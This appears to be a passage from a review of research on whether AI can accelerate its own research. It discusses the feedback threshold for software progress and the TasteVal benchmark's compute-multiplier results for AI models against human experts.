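The paper also estimates how close AI research is to accelerating without more people or chips. A tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as a tenfold increase in training compute. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 15 points raise research productivity tenfold, or about 15 percent per point. The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, based on engineers' reports since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 15 points would raise research productivity only about fourfold, too little to sustain the loop, though the gain per point appears to be growing.

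This conclusion depends on assuming a threefold yearly gain in software. With Ho's tenfold figure, *r* is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may have grown much faster than the paper assumes now that companies run so many agents, which would lower *r* again. The rates of software progress are too uncertain to tell whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

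#### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how far better judgement reduces the need for experiments, which is closer to the elasticity itself. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

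The score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because of the experts' salaries. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

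The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, showed no such acceleration and doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible because experts make most of their progress early and improve slowly after that, so a model that ends up only slightly better may pass the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend matters more to someone short of chips, while the slower one matters more to someone who wants results that people could not reach.

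There is also weak evidence that compute for reasoning can replace compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting, which raised its compute efficiency 1.38-fold and its total cost by 53 percent. The evidence is weak because the interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from models, and none contained a newly invented component. But neither did any from the human experts, who mostly combined published methods, so the problems or the time limit may have left little room for invention. The models also had a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Real research often lacks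 a clear score, and nobody in these tests had to choose which problem to work on.

The test used a single chip, so it cannot show whether the same judgement works for experiments near the size of a frontier model. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about experiments of that size. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what would follow if the judgement does work at that scale. In one forecasting model, the chance that better research judgement alone would produce an explosion rises from 51 to 88 percent. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent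 of the budget.
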